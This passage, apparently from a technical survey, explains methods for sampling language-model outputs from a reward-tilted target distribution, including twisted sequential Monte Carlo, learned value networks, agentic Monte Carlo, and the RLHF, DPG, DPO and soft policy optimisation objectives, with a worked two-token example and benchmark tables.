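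A weight computed from the prefix alone doesn't suit a reward that arrives only at the end. With no partial rewards, every prefix gets the same score, so all the weights are 1 until the last token, and resampling before then only discards particles at random. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for how much more error a prefix-only weight has than the exact one. The difference depends on how far the average over continuations, which the prefix-only weight leaves out, is from 1.

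Their own method also works without training. It generates text with 16 particles, in blocks of 64 tokens for code and 512 for maths and science, and weights each block by its prefix rewards alone. (They write ψ_t for a prefix reward, not for a twist.) When it resamples, it proposes a new last block for each duplicated particle with a low reward. A Metropolis–Hastings step then accepts or rejects the new block at random, with probabilities designed to preserve a given distribution. Only this step looks ahead, by estimating the optimal twist, which is the average over continuations, from two short rollouts for the old block and two for the new one.

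On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, this raised accuracy over prefix-only SMC from 78.7% to 87.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.8% to 78.1% for DeepSeek-Math-7B. On a set of maths problems, it raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy from 51.6% to 60.4%. The baseline leaves out both the lookahead and the replacement step, so we can't credit these gains to the lookahead alone.

The HumanEval scores need more caution. The reward runs unit tests on the code during generation, and Markovic-Voronov and colleagues don't state whether these tests also determine the final score. If they do, the method uses the grading tests to search for its answers. In a test on 82 of the problems, the method's accuracy rose to 94% with about 144,000 tokens per problem, while best-of-N sampling levelled off at 73%. But that version of best-of-N ranked responses by the base model's probability and didn't use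 the tests, so the two methods didn't have the same information.

The weighting and replacement steps also target different distributions, and the replacement step applies only to particles with low rewards. The method therefore has no single well-defined target, and the convergence guarantee of standard SMC doesn't carry over to it. This matters if the goal is to sample from π*, but much less if it is to find a correct program.

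### Agents behind an API

When the proposal q is the base model, SMC can run on a model that returns text but no probabilities, as commercial models behind an API often do. The ratio π_ref/q is then 1, so the weights contain only twists. The two-token table does not show this advantage, which Hwang and colleagues use in Agentic Monte Carlo (AMC), published in June 2026.

AMC runs 15 copies of an agent in parallel, each in its own copy of the task. A step is a whole action, such as a search or a click, followed by the environment's reply. A separate, much smaller open model estimates the reward still to come, and AMC uses this estimate in place of the twist. AMC resamples only once or twice per task, at steps chosen by cross-validation, so the estimator runs rarely and adds little computation. In an online shop, for example, AMC resamples after step 6 of at most 10.

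Hwang and colleagues derive the weights with the soft value, β log V, but they train the estimator to predict expected future reward, because that requires only one recorded trajectory per example. As the two-token example showed, expected reward undervalues prefixes with a few very good continuations. In a full SMC run, the final weights would correct for this. AMC instead returns the trajectory with the highest reward. This suits a user who wants one good result, but the trajectory isn't a sample from π*.

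The weights also cover the environment's replies, so the underlying target is the tilted distribution over whole records from the section on deriving the next-token rule. That distribution gives favorable random replies more probability than the environment does. This is legitimate in a simulator, where the user can keep the copy in which the agent was lucky, but not for an agent that acts once in the real world.

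The experiments covered a simulated shop (WebShop), school science tasks (SciWorld) and a crafting game (TextCraft). The table gives the best trajectory's score, averaged over three trials.

| Task | Model | One attempt | Best of 15 | AMC with 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
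| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over one attempt comes from making 15 attempts. AMC adds clear gains for GPT-4.1-mini. For GPT-5.1, its gains on the first two tasks are less than two standard errors, and on TextCraft it does clearly worse than best of 15. The quality of the value estimates also matters. When Hwang and colleagues prompted an untrained model to estimate values, SMC did no better than best of 15 in several settings.

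They suggest that GPT-5.1 solves TextCraft in short, confident trajectories, which give the estimator little variety to learn from, so it sometimes removes good ones. Resampling can remove good trajectories even when the values are perfect. Suppose there are two trajectories, one certain to succeed with reward 1 and the other certain to fail with reward 0. Without resampling, best of two always succeeds. At β = 1, resampling fills each slot with the successful trajectory with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73, which raises the average reward from 0.50 to 0.73. But about 7% of the time both slots receive the failing trajectory, and best of two fails.

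## Learning to predict the continuation value

Twisted SMC needs only one particle when its twists equal the continuation value V, so the compute it needs depends mostly on how accurate the twists are. Several methods train a network to predict V, which moves the sum over continuations from generation to training. The naive rollouts described earlier use about 100 million tokens to produce one 500-token response. A training set of 100,000 responses of that length takes half as many tokens, and the trained network can then guide any number of new responses. The network's accuracy depends on which prefixes the training data contain and on the loss, because networks trained with some published losses don't converge to V.

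### Regression and classification on finished responses

The most direct method samples complete responses from the base model, computes their tilts, and labels every prefix of a response with the tilt of the whole. The network ψ then minimises the squared error

Σ_t ( ψ(y_{1:t}) − φ(y) )²

A single label can be far from V, but the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average label. V is by definition the average tilt over base-model continuations, so this prediction equals V. In the two-token example, half of the responses that start with B have tilt 9 and half have tilt 1, so the best prediction for B is 5. The prefixes may come from any source, but the base model must generate the continuations, because otherwise the average label is not V.

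FUDGE, which Yang and Klein published in 2021, uses classification instead. Zhao and colleagues write its loss as

−Σ_t [ φ(y) log ψ(y_{1:t}) + (1 − φ(y)) log(1 − ψ(y_{1:t})) ]

This treats the tilt as the probability that the response has some desired property, and the best prediction is again the average tilt. The tilt must lie between 0 and 1, so for a general reward we first divide every tilt by the largest one. In the example, BB then gets the label 1 and every other response gets 1/9. The network learns 1/9 for A and 5/9 for B, which have the correct ratio of 5. When β is small, this rescaling leaves most labels close to zero. If the highest reward is 5 and β = 0.1, a response with a reward of 4 gets a label of about 0.00005.

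Both losses have noisy labels when high rewards are rare. In the earlier rollout example, where one continuation in 100 earns a reward of 5 at β = 0.5, V is about 221 but the labels have a standard deviation of about 2,190. Estimating V to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 9,800 continuations. A network can pool data from similar prefixes, so it needs fewer for each one, but it still needs many responses that earn the rare high reward.

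### Matching neighbouring steps

Soft Q-learning avoids rollout noise by penalising violations of the recursion that links V for a prefix to V for its one-token extensions:

Σ_{t<T} ( log Σ_a π_ref(a | y_{1:t}) ψ̄(y_{1:t}, a) − log ψ(y_{1:t}) )² + ( log φ(y) − log ψ(y) )²

The bar marks outputs that the update treats as fixed numbers. Only the last term contains the reward, so its effect must propagate back to the earlier prefixes. In the example, the network first learns that BB has value 9 and BA has value 1. The label for B is then log(0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 9) = log 5, which is exact.

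The formula averages over the next token explicitly, so training needs no base-model rollouts and can use prefixes from any distribution that covers the ones of interest. The drawback is that the labels depend on the network's own predictions. If the network estimates 3 for BB instead of 9, the label for B becomes log 2. Over a long response, such errors pass from each position to the one before it.

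Zhao and colleagues derive this loss from SMC. When the twists choose the tokens, each squared term is the squared logarithm of an incremental weight, so a loss of zero means that every weight is 1. The same derivation with an arbitrary policy q gives another known loss, path consistency:

( log ψ(y_{1:t}) − log ψ(y_{1:t−1}) − log[ q(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) / π_ref(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) ] )²

By the next-token rule, this loss is zero for every token when ψ is V and q is the target policy, so it can be used to train a value network and a policy together. But if q stays fixed at the base model, the network learns the expected reward instead of the soft value. Applied from a prefix to the end of the response, the loss is then (log φ(y) − log ψ(y_{1:t}))², which is smallest on average when log ψ is the average of r/β. Zhao and colleagues note that a 2023 method by Deng and Raffel minimises this loss, with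 more weight on later positions.

### Comparing target prefixes with other prefixes

V also equals a ratio of probabilities. A prefix has probability π_ref(y_{1:t}) V(y_{1:t}) / Z under the target, so dividing by its base probability leaves V/Z. SIXO, which Lawson and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns this ratio by training a classifier to tell prefixes of target responses from prefixes of base-model responses. The classifier gives a prefix the probability ψ/(1 + ψ) of coming from the target, and its loss at each length is

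−E_{π*}[ log( ψ/(1 + ψ) ) ] − E_{π_ref}[ log( 1/(1 + ψ) ) ]

At the optimum, ψ is the odds that a prefix came from the target rather than the base. In the example, the first token is B in 55.6% of target responses and 20% of base responses, so ψ(B) = 0.556/0.2 = 2.78. Similarly, ψ(A) = 0.444/0.8 = 0.556. ψ(B) is therefore 5 times ψ(A), as it should be.

Contrastive twist learning (CTL), the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, minimises a KL divergence at each length:

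Σ_t KL( π*(y_{1:t}) || π_ψ(y_{1:t}) ), where π_ψ(y_{1:t}) ∝ π_ref(y_{1:t}) ψ(y_{1:t})

To reduce it, training follows the direction

E_{π*}[ ∇ log ψ(y_{1:t}) ] − E_{π_ψ}[ ∇ log ψ(y_{1:t}) ]

The first term raises the twists of positive samples, which are prefixes drawn from the target. The second lowers the twists of negative samples, which are prefixes drawn from the distribution that the current twists imply. If all twists start at 1, B has a probability of 0.2 under that distribution and 0.556 under the target. The average update therefore raises log ψ(B) and lowers log ψ(A) by equal amounts, and it reaches zero once ψ(B) is five times ψ(A). CTL determines V only up to a constant for each length, which is enough for choosing tokens and resampling.

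SIXO's update is similar, but it multiplies each positive sample's contribution by 1/(1 + ψ), the classifier's probability of getting that sample wrong. SIXO can draw exact negative samples from the base model, whereas CTL needs negative samples from π_ψ, whose normalising constant is unknown, so it has to approximate them with importance sampling.

Both methods need samples from π*, but the twists are being learned in order to produce such samples. Exact samples can come from rejection sampling or, for infilling, from the base model's own text, as for the upper bound on log Z. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues draw K responses using the current twists and weight them by the true tilt. Each weighted response then gives one positive sample at each length.

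The bias of these approximate samples depends on the proposal. In the two-token example, four draws from the base model, weighted by their tilts, give positive samples that start with B only 35% of the time on average, so CTL trained on them would settle at a probability of 0.35 for B instead of 0.556. If the proposal also uses the twists to sample tokens, better twists make the weights more equal and the positive samples less biased, and with the exact V there is no bias.

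Early in training, however, the twists are poor. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports a related problem in models that generate a sequence by refining it over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Using the learned twists to guide positive sampling gave worse results than using Monte Carlo estimates of the reward, which the paper attributes to severely undertrained twists. Results improved steadily as the Monte Carlo estimates covered 25%, 50% and then 75% of training, but this required more computation.

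### Controlled decoding and the expected reward

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a "prefix scorer" with similar losses but a different label. They use the reward itself, so the network learns the expected reward of the base model's continuations:

m(y_{1:t}) = E_{π_ref}[ r(y) | y_{1:t} ]

One version, CD-FUDGE, fits m by regression on base-model rollouts. The other, CD-Q, matches the score of each prefix to the average score of its one-token extensions. During generation, the sampler draws tokens from π_ref(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) · exp(m(y_{1:t})/β), normalised over the vocabulary. (Mudgal and colleagues write λ for 1/β.)

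They prove that this rule is optimal, but for a token-by-token objective. At each prefix, the rule gives the next-token distribution p that maximises

E_{a∼p}[ m(y_{1:t−1}, a) ] − β KL( p || π_ref(· | y_{1:t−1}) )

Like any use of the expected reward, this objective assumes that the base model, not the guided sampler, will write everything after the next token. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is more restrictive than the sequence-level one.

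In the two-token example, the expected reward makes the first token B with probability 0.43 instead of 0.556, and Jensen's inequality explains the difference. Because the exponential function is convex, the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials:

exp( E[r]/β ) ≤ E[ exp(r/β) ] = V

The two sides are equal only if all continuations have the same reward. This is true of the continuations after A, so controlled decoding gives A its correct weight of 1. The rewards after B differ, so B gets a weight of 3 instead of 5. The method undervalues a candidate more when the rewards after it vary more, so the error doesn't cancel in the normalisation as it would if every candidate were undervalued by the same factor.

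If the reward over continuations is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, the soft value is m + σ²/(2β). Suppose β = 0.5 and two candidate tokens have the same expected reward, but σ is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The exact rule favours the first by an extra factor of about 4.5, because the policy can choose later tokens that lead to its better outcomes, and controlled decoding omits this factor.

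How much this matters depends on the rewards. In the two-token example, controlled decoding still achieves about 91% of the possible improvement in J over the base model. It does far worse when good outcomes are rare. Suppose one continuation in 100 earns a reward of 5, the rest earn 0, and β = 0.5. The expected reward is then 0.05, so controlled decoding gives the token a weight of 1.1 instead of 221.

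Zhao and colleagues object that the method mixes two valid samplers. If the tilt is the reward itself, the sampler should multiply the base probability by the learned value without exponentiating it. If the tilt is exp(r/β), the network should learn the average of exp(r/β), which requires changing only the training labels.

The expected reward doesn't depend on β, so one trained network works at every penalty strength, while V has to be learned again for each β. Expected rewards for different goals can also be added together, so Mudgal and colleagues combine several prefix scorers during generation without retraining.

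The paper also proposes a blockwise version, which samples K continuations of M tokens each from the base model, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and repeats. This version reaches the same reward as best-of-K sampling while using a K up to ten times smaller. Because it always keeps the top-scoring block, it doesn't sample from π* even with perfect scores.

### Measured distances from the target

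In 2024, Zhao and colleagues compared four of these losses by measuring how far the resulting samplers were from π*, using estimates of log Z from SMC. Each sampler used its learned twists to choose tokens, with no resampling. There were three tasks:

- **Toxic stories.** The model and story opening were those of the test on rare outputs, but the tilt was the classifier's probability that the text was toxic, with no threshold.
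- **Reviews.** GPT2-Medium continued the words "I bought this". The tilt was a classifier's probability of a one-star review.
- **Infilling.** TinyStories-33M wrote 15 tokens to lead into 10 given ones. The tilt was the base model's probability of those 10 tokens, and the results are averages over 2,000 different endings.

The comparison includes two methods that train a policy q directly, without learning twists. PPO minimises KL(q || π*), and distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(π* || q). Lower numbers are better.

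| Method | Toxic: KL(q‖π*) | Toxic: KL(π*‖q) | Reviews: KL(q‖π*) | Reviews: KL(π*‖q) | Infilling: KL(q‖π*) | Infilling: KL(π*‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
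| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

On toxic stories, the method with the lowest value of each KL divergence is one that minimises that divergence. PPO, which trains on its own samples, has the lowest KL(q || π*), which is large when q produces text that is rare under the target π*. CTL has the lowest KL(π* || q), which is large when q rarely produces text that is common under π*. Its value is 1.07, compared with 1.12 for DPG, which minimises the same divergence.

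The choice of divergence doesn't explain the results on the reviews. CTL has the lowest divergence in both directions. PPO has the highest average even in the direction it minimises, so a loss with the right minimum is not enough if training doesn't get close to it. PPO's rank among the weaker methods is uncertain, though, because its reported margin in that direction is ±0.31.

Of the three tasks, only infilling used exact positive samples in the main comparison, and there DPG clearly does best in both directions of the KL divergence. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to DPG using those samples directly. CTL also uses them but has to approximate its negative samples. SIXO's negative samples are exact, and it does slightly better than CTL. PPO doesn't use the exact samples, and its KL(π* || q) is almost three times DPG's. Zhao and colleagues recommend DPG when exact target samples are available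 and CTL when they are not.

FUDGE would converge to V with enough data, but it has the worst result of the four twist learners in five of the six columns. A likely reason is that it learns only from base-model responses, which rarely have a high tilt. In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) used the same model, story opening and classifier, and rejection sampling accepted only 0.99% of the base model's responses, so the average label was about 0.01.

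These were small models, even for 2024, and the tilts never exceeded 1. The ranking may change for long responses or for a learned reward with a small β. Some of the same researchers later found some further support for CTL. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a sampler to find a model's low-reward outputs so that further training can make them less likely. They minimise KL(π* || q) because the sampler should cover as many kinds of bad output as possible. In their preliminary experiments, a modified CTL loss did best among losses of this type.

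### Prefixes that the base model rarely writes

Training on base-model responses gives the network few examples of the prefixes it will have to score. Suppose guidance doubles the probability of the chosen token at 20 positions. The resulting prefix is then about a million times as likely under the guided sampler as under the base model, so the training data may contain nothing like it. With unlimited data the network would learn the right value for this prefix, but with a realistic amount it has to extrapolate.

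Kim and colleagues deliberately made this problem worse by raising the toxicity classifier's probability to the tenth power, which corresponds to β = 0.1 with the log-probability as the reward. Rejection sampling then accepted only 0.06% of responses, and CTL with a small twist network had trouble learning.

Their remedy alternates between the base model and the twists. They fine-tune the base model on samples from twisted SMC, then train new twists for the fine-tuned model π_new. To keep the target the same, they change the tilt to

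φ_new(y) = π_ref(y) φ(y) / π_new(y)

Multiplying by π_new gives back π_ref(y) φ(y), so the reward counts only once however many rounds they run.

Kim and colleagues used 100 particles in training and 50 in testing. With each round, the samples came closer to the target in toxicity. KL(π* || q) fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after the first round but barely changed after the second, reaching 7.02. This is still a large divergence, since at 7 the target typically gives its own samples about 1,100 times the probability that the trained sampler does.

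Liu and colleagues tested a similar idea on larger models in 2025. Iterative value refinement (IVR) first samples four responses per prompt from the base model, labels each prefix with the reward of its full response, and trains a value network on these labels by squared error. The sampler guided by this network then generates the responses for the next round of training. Liu and colleagues use two rounds, with a guidance strength that corresponds to β = 0.5.

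The problem has two separate parts, which the paper describes together as a gap between the base policy and the optimal policy. First, the network needs to train on the prefixes it will score. Second, for it to learn the exact V, the base model has to write the continuations, so guided responses should supply only the prefixes unless the labels change too. IVR uses the plain reward of guided responses, so it learns the expected reward when the guided sampler writes the rest.

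In the two-token example, this error has the opposite sign from controlled decoding's. If the guided sampler continues optimally after B, the second round scores B at 1.98, because it leaves out the KL penalty of 0.37 that the soft value subtracts.

| Label for a prefix | Who writes the rest | Score of B minus score of A | First token is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Base model | 1.10 | 0.429 |
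| Tilt (score is β log of the average) | Base model | 1.61 | 0.556 |
| Reward | Guided sampler | 1.98 | 0.644 |
| Reward minus later KL penalty | Guided sampler | 1.61 | 0.556 |

Another difficulty is that IVR's pseudocode replaces the base model with the guided sampler after each round, without a correction like that of Kim and colleagues, so the guidance would accumulate. The table follows the formula in the paper's text, which keeps the original base model.

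Liu and colleagues tested IVR on summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and on dialogue with an 8-billion-parameter one, using a 1-billion-parameter value network for both. The reward columns below come from a beam search that generates text in blocks and keeps the highest-valued candidates. VAS is a 2024 method that learns values by combining rollout labels with neighbouring-step labels. For the win rates, GPT-4 compared responses with those of the base model. The last column estimates training computation per batch, in units of 10^15 operations.

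| Method | Reward, summaries | Reward, dialogue | Win rate, dialogue | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 | not reported | not reported |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 | 64.85% | 0.25 |
| VAS | 4.15 | about 2.7 | 68.49% | 0.25 |
| IVR, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 | not reported | not reported |
| IVR, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 | 77.52% | 2.00 |
| DPO | not reported | not reported | 72.45% | 4.00 |

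Only the difference between one and two rounds reflects the effect of retraining with guided samples. That difference is 0.3 for dialogue but 0.05 for summaries, where more of the gain comes from sampling several responses per prompt. A third round raised the dialogue reward only slightly, to 3.15. IVR also takes eight times as much training computation as FUDGE, and Liu and colleagues don't report how FUDGE performs with the same amount.

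With sampling instead of search, IVR reached a summary reward of about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8 from the base model, while the other methods stayed below 3.2. IVR thus gets more reward for the same divergence. The experiments didn't measure the distance from π*, so they can't show whether IVR's labels overshoot in practice as they do in the two-token example.

The learned values also worked for models that hadn't generated the training data. A value network trained on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model raised the average reward by 11.5 for a 1-billion-parameter model, 11.8 for the 3-billion-parameter model itself and 12.8 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The exact V is different for each base model, so the network probably learned more about which text the reward model favours than about how a particular base model would continue.

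## Training the policy so that it absorbs the sum

Guiding generation with a value network requires running a second model at every token. Training can instead change the language model's own next-token probabilities until they match those of π*, so generation takes no more computation than it did with the base model. Ordinary RLHF does this, and it never computes V or Z because its gradient requires only complete responses and their rewards.

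### Why Z drops out of the gradient

Training adjusts the weights θ of a policy π_θ to raise J. Since J(π_θ) = β log Z − β KL(π_θ || π*) and Z doesn't depend on θ, raising J is the same as lowering the divergence from π*. For a single response, let the residual be

d(y) = β log( π_θ(y) / π*(y) ) = β log( π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y) + β log Z

The gradient of β KL(π_θ || π*) is then

E_{y∼π_θ}[ d(y) ∇ log π_θ(y) ]

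where ∇ log π_θ(y) is the change in the weights that makes y more probable. The average of ∇ log π_θ(y) over the policy's own responses is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. Multiplying that average by the constant β log Z still gives zero, so Z drops out. The direction that raises J is

E_{y∼π_θ}[ ( r(y) − β log( π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) ) ) ∇ log π_θ(y) ]

Everything in the average is easy to compute for a finished response.

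The two-token example confirms this. Training starts from the base model at β = 1, and the only adjustable weight is the log-odds of B as the first token. Raising it changes log π_θ(y) at a rate of 0.8 for responses that start with B and −0.2 for those that start with A. Only BB has a reward, so the gradient of J is 0.1 · 2.20 · 0.8 ≈ 0.18. Subtracting log Z ≈ 0.59 from every coefficient lowers the gradient by 0.2 · 0.59 · 0.8 ≈ 0.09 through responses that start with B and raises it by 0.8 · 0.59 · 0.2 ≈ 0.09 through those that start with A, so it remains 0.18.

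Training still has to account for the continuations, and does so by sampling them. How it changes the first token's probability depends on the average reward, minus later penalties, of the responses the current policy generates after that token. For B, this average starts at the base model's expected reward of 1.10. As the policy gets better at choosing the second token, the average rises to the soft value of 1.61, and the best probability of choosing B first rises from 0.429 to 0.556. The policy reaches the exact rule without anyone estimating V.

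PPO's value network predicts the returns of the current policy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes PPO as using these predictions purely to reduce noise, while introducing some bias.

### The divergence in the other direction

Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(π* || π_θ) instead. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, start from the fact that samples from π* would reduce this to ordinary supervised training, which follows E_{π*}[∇ log π_θ(y)]. Without such samples, the same direction is

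(1/Z) · E_{y∼π_θ}[ ( π_ref(y) φ(y) / π_θ(y) ) ∇ log π_θ(y) ]

Z appears in this formula but only rescales the learning rate, so it is left out. With many prompts, leaving it out also gives more weight to prompts with a high Z(x).

π* minimises both divergences if the policy can represent it. If the policy can't, minimising them leads to different compromises. Suppose the policy must choose the second token independently of the first. In the two-token example, the target has two common responses, AA and BB, and this policy can't produce both often without also producing AB and BA.

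| Response | π* | Policy with lowest KL(π_θ ‖ π*) | Policy with lowest KL(π* ‖ π_θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.400 | 0.032 | 0.202 |
| AB | 0.044 | 0.138 | 0.242 |
| BA | 0.056 | 0.158 | 0.253 |
| BB | 0.500 | 0.672 | 0.302 |

The RLHF direction nearly drops AA. This mode-dropping happens because KL(π_θ || π*) penalises a policy more for writing responses that are rare under the target than for leaving out a common one. DPG's direction keeps both common responses but puts half of its probability on AB and BA, which together have 10% under the target. A real language model can condition on earlier tokens, so both effects should be milder.

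Sampling can also cause mode-dropping, even in DPG. When π_θ rarely produces a response that π* favours, the few batches that contain it give it an enormous weight. The weights also grow exponentially with the reward. If two responses have the same probability under the base model and the same probability under the policy, a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1 gives the higher-reward response about 22,000 times the weight of the other. Parshakova and colleagues' first version sampled from π_θ and had difficulty converging. They switched to a fixed proposal and replaced it with the current policy only when the policy predicted held-out data better than the proposal did.

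They tested this version on 30-bit strings that had to contain a particular pattern. The target was a base network multiplied by an exponential tilt, simple enough that rejection sampling could provide exact samples. On average, DPG's cross-entropy on test strings was within 2% of that of a network trained on the exact samples. With a base network trained on only 500 strings, DPG produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the base network did. DPG also did best in Zhao and colleagues' infilling results, which also relied on exact samples. Neither test shows how DPG performs with a learned reward and a small β.

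### Cancelling Z in preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both the reward model and sampling during training. It starts by solving the formula for π* for the reward:

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z cancels. Putting π_θ in place of π* gives the DPO loss for a preferred response y^w and a rejected response y^l:

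−log σ( β log( π_θ(y^w) / π_ref(y^w) ) − β log( π_θ(y^l) / π_ref(y^l) ) )

In the two-token example, the log-ratio under π* is log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for BB and log(0.4/0.72) = −0.59 for AA. The difference, 2.20, equals the difference in reward, so it gives BB the correct 90% chance of winning against AA.

But a pair determines only the ratio of two probabilities. If the data contain only comparisons of AA with BB, the loss is as low as possible whenever BB is 1.25 times as probable as AA. The target has this ratio, with probabilities of 0.50 for BB and 0.40 for AA, but so does a policy that gives them 0.05 and 0.04 and puts the remaining 0.91 on AB and BA. DPO therefore needs comparisons that connect all the responses that matter, or a network that generalises well to responses outside the data.

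*From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) shows a related effect in practice, where the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses can fall during DPO training while the gap between them widens. Part of the fall is unavoidable. Averaged over the base model's responses, log(π_θ/π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref || π_θ), which is negative for any policy that differs from the base model and is −0.37 for π* in the two-token example. Developers often fine-tune the base model on the preferred responses before running DPO, so those responses resemble the base model's own and their log-ratios must fall on average. The lost probability goes to responses outside the data, which could cause overfitting, according to the paper.

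### Reading values from single tokens

The DPO loss treats a response as one unit, but the policy it trains assigns probabilities token by token. By the next-token rule, the log-ratio of tuned to base probability for each token equals the change in log V at the optimum, and these changes add up to r/β − log Z along a complete response. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO again from this relation, with the soft value of the prompt cancelling between the two responses as β log Z did before. (In recalling the original derivation, they print the normalising term in the formula for r as −Z(x), where it should be +β log Z(x).)

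For BB, the probabilities give log(0.556/0.2) = 1.02 and log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, the same shares as the earlier split by soft value. The other responses work out as well:

| Response | First token's log-ratio | Second token's log-ratio | Sum = r/β − log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | −0.59 | 0 | −0.59 |
| AB | −0.59 | 0 | −0.59 |
| BA | 1.02 | −1.61 | −0.59 |
| BB | 1.02 | 0.59 | 1.61 |

BA and AA have the same total because neither earns a reward. In BA, the first token gets credit for making BB possible, but the second token loses more than that credit.

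DPO's log-ratios avoid the ambiguity of ordinary prefix scores, because only one way of dividing the reward among tokens makes the policy's next-token probabilities sum to one. Unlike GenARM's log-probabilities, they also include the base-model weighting that V requires.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for this credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, a salary of 250k instead of 38k and a "management" position instead of an entry-level one. The log-ratios changed mainly at the wrong words. This is encouraging, but it is a qualitative check on hand-picked examples, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study.

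### Fitting the log-ratio of a whole response

Finding a correct answer to a hard programming problem can take thousands of attempts. PPO uses the answer for one small update and then discards it, because its gradient is an average over the current policy's responses. Multiplying each term by π_θ(y)/μ(y), where μ is the policy that generated the response, corrects for older data. But if each token in a 500-token response is only 1% more probable under π_θ than under μ, this ratio is about 145.

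The residual d(y) offers another way to use old data. It is zero for every response when π_θ = π*, whoever wrote the response, so training can minimise its square. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, revised in October 2026, shows that the gradient of the squared error, up to a constant factor, is

E_{y∼μ}[ d(y) ∇ log π_θ(y) ]

This is the RLHF gradient with μ in place of π_θ and no ratio to correct for the change. But Z no longer drops out, so learning from old data requires knowing it. The average of ∇ log π_θ(y) over another policy's responses is generally not zero, so an error in β log Z biases the gradient.

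Path consistency, which Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2017 to train a policy and a value network together, applies the same idea to any stretch of a response: its log-ratios should add up to the change in log V. Cohen and colleagues remove the value network in Soft Policy Optimization (SPO). They define the soft value of a prefix as an estimate of β log Z plus β times the sum of the policy's log-ratios so far. These values satisfy path consistency by definition. They also satisfy the soft Bellman equation for any policy, because

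Σ_a π_ref(a | y_{1:t}) · π_θ(a | y_{1:t}) / π_ref(a | y_{1:t}) = Σ_a π_θ(a | y_{1:t}) = 1

Only the last value can be wrong, and it is wrong when it differs from the reward. That difference is d(y), so SPO fits whole responses even though it has a value for every prefix.

Cohen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming contest problems, with a reward of 0 for a correct program and −1 for an incorrect one. To estimate Z, they sampled 800 base-model responses per problem before training. One SPO run used only new responses, while another drew half its data from earlier runs, a 70-billion-parameter model and human solutions. PPO solved 8.4% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 6.0% for the first SPO run and 6.3% for the second. With ten attempts per problem, both SPO runs did better than PPO, whose score declined somewhat during training because the model learned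 to repeat one solution. SPO also ran about 85% faster, mainly because the models generating the responses needed updating less often.

These scores are weak evidence of which method is closer to π*. Cohen and colleagues set β ≈ 0.087, which gives an incorrect program a tilt of 1/100,000. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, π* solves it 99% of the time. All three trained models are therefore very far from π*, unless the base model's success rate is below one in 100,000 on most of the test problems.

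### Fitting every token

A single residual for a whole response doesn't identify which token caused the error. For example, when π_θ is still the base model, the residual for BA is 0.59, so fitting the whole response lowers the probability of both tokens, although B should become more likely as the first token. Responses ending in BB correct this on average, but the updates are noisy.

With the soft value of every prefix, each token has its own residual:

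e_t = β log( π_θ(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) / π_ref(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) ) − [ S(y_{1:t}) − S(y_{1:t−1}) ]

For BA, these residuals are −1.02 and 1.61, which raise the probability of the first B and lower that of the A after it. They add up to the response's residual of 0.59. Response-level regression squares the sum of the e_t, while soft-value token regression sums their squares. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* proves that both losses are zero only at π*, if the data cover every response, the network can represent π*, and each token has a deterministic effect. Their gradients differ at other policies, so if the network can't represent π*, training may lead to a different policy under each loss.

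(The paper uses the checkpoint that wrote the responses as the reference policy instead of a fixed base model. Each exact step then tilts the result of the previous one, so two steps at β = 1 reach the target for β = 0.5. For a first step from the base model, the target is π*.)

The paper's main method also fits each token, but it uses the expected reward under the sampling policy instead of the soft value. This substitution makes the method much easier to run and changes its target.

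| Regression | What it must know | First token is B | Response is BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Reward, and Z for each prompt | 0.556 | 0.500 |
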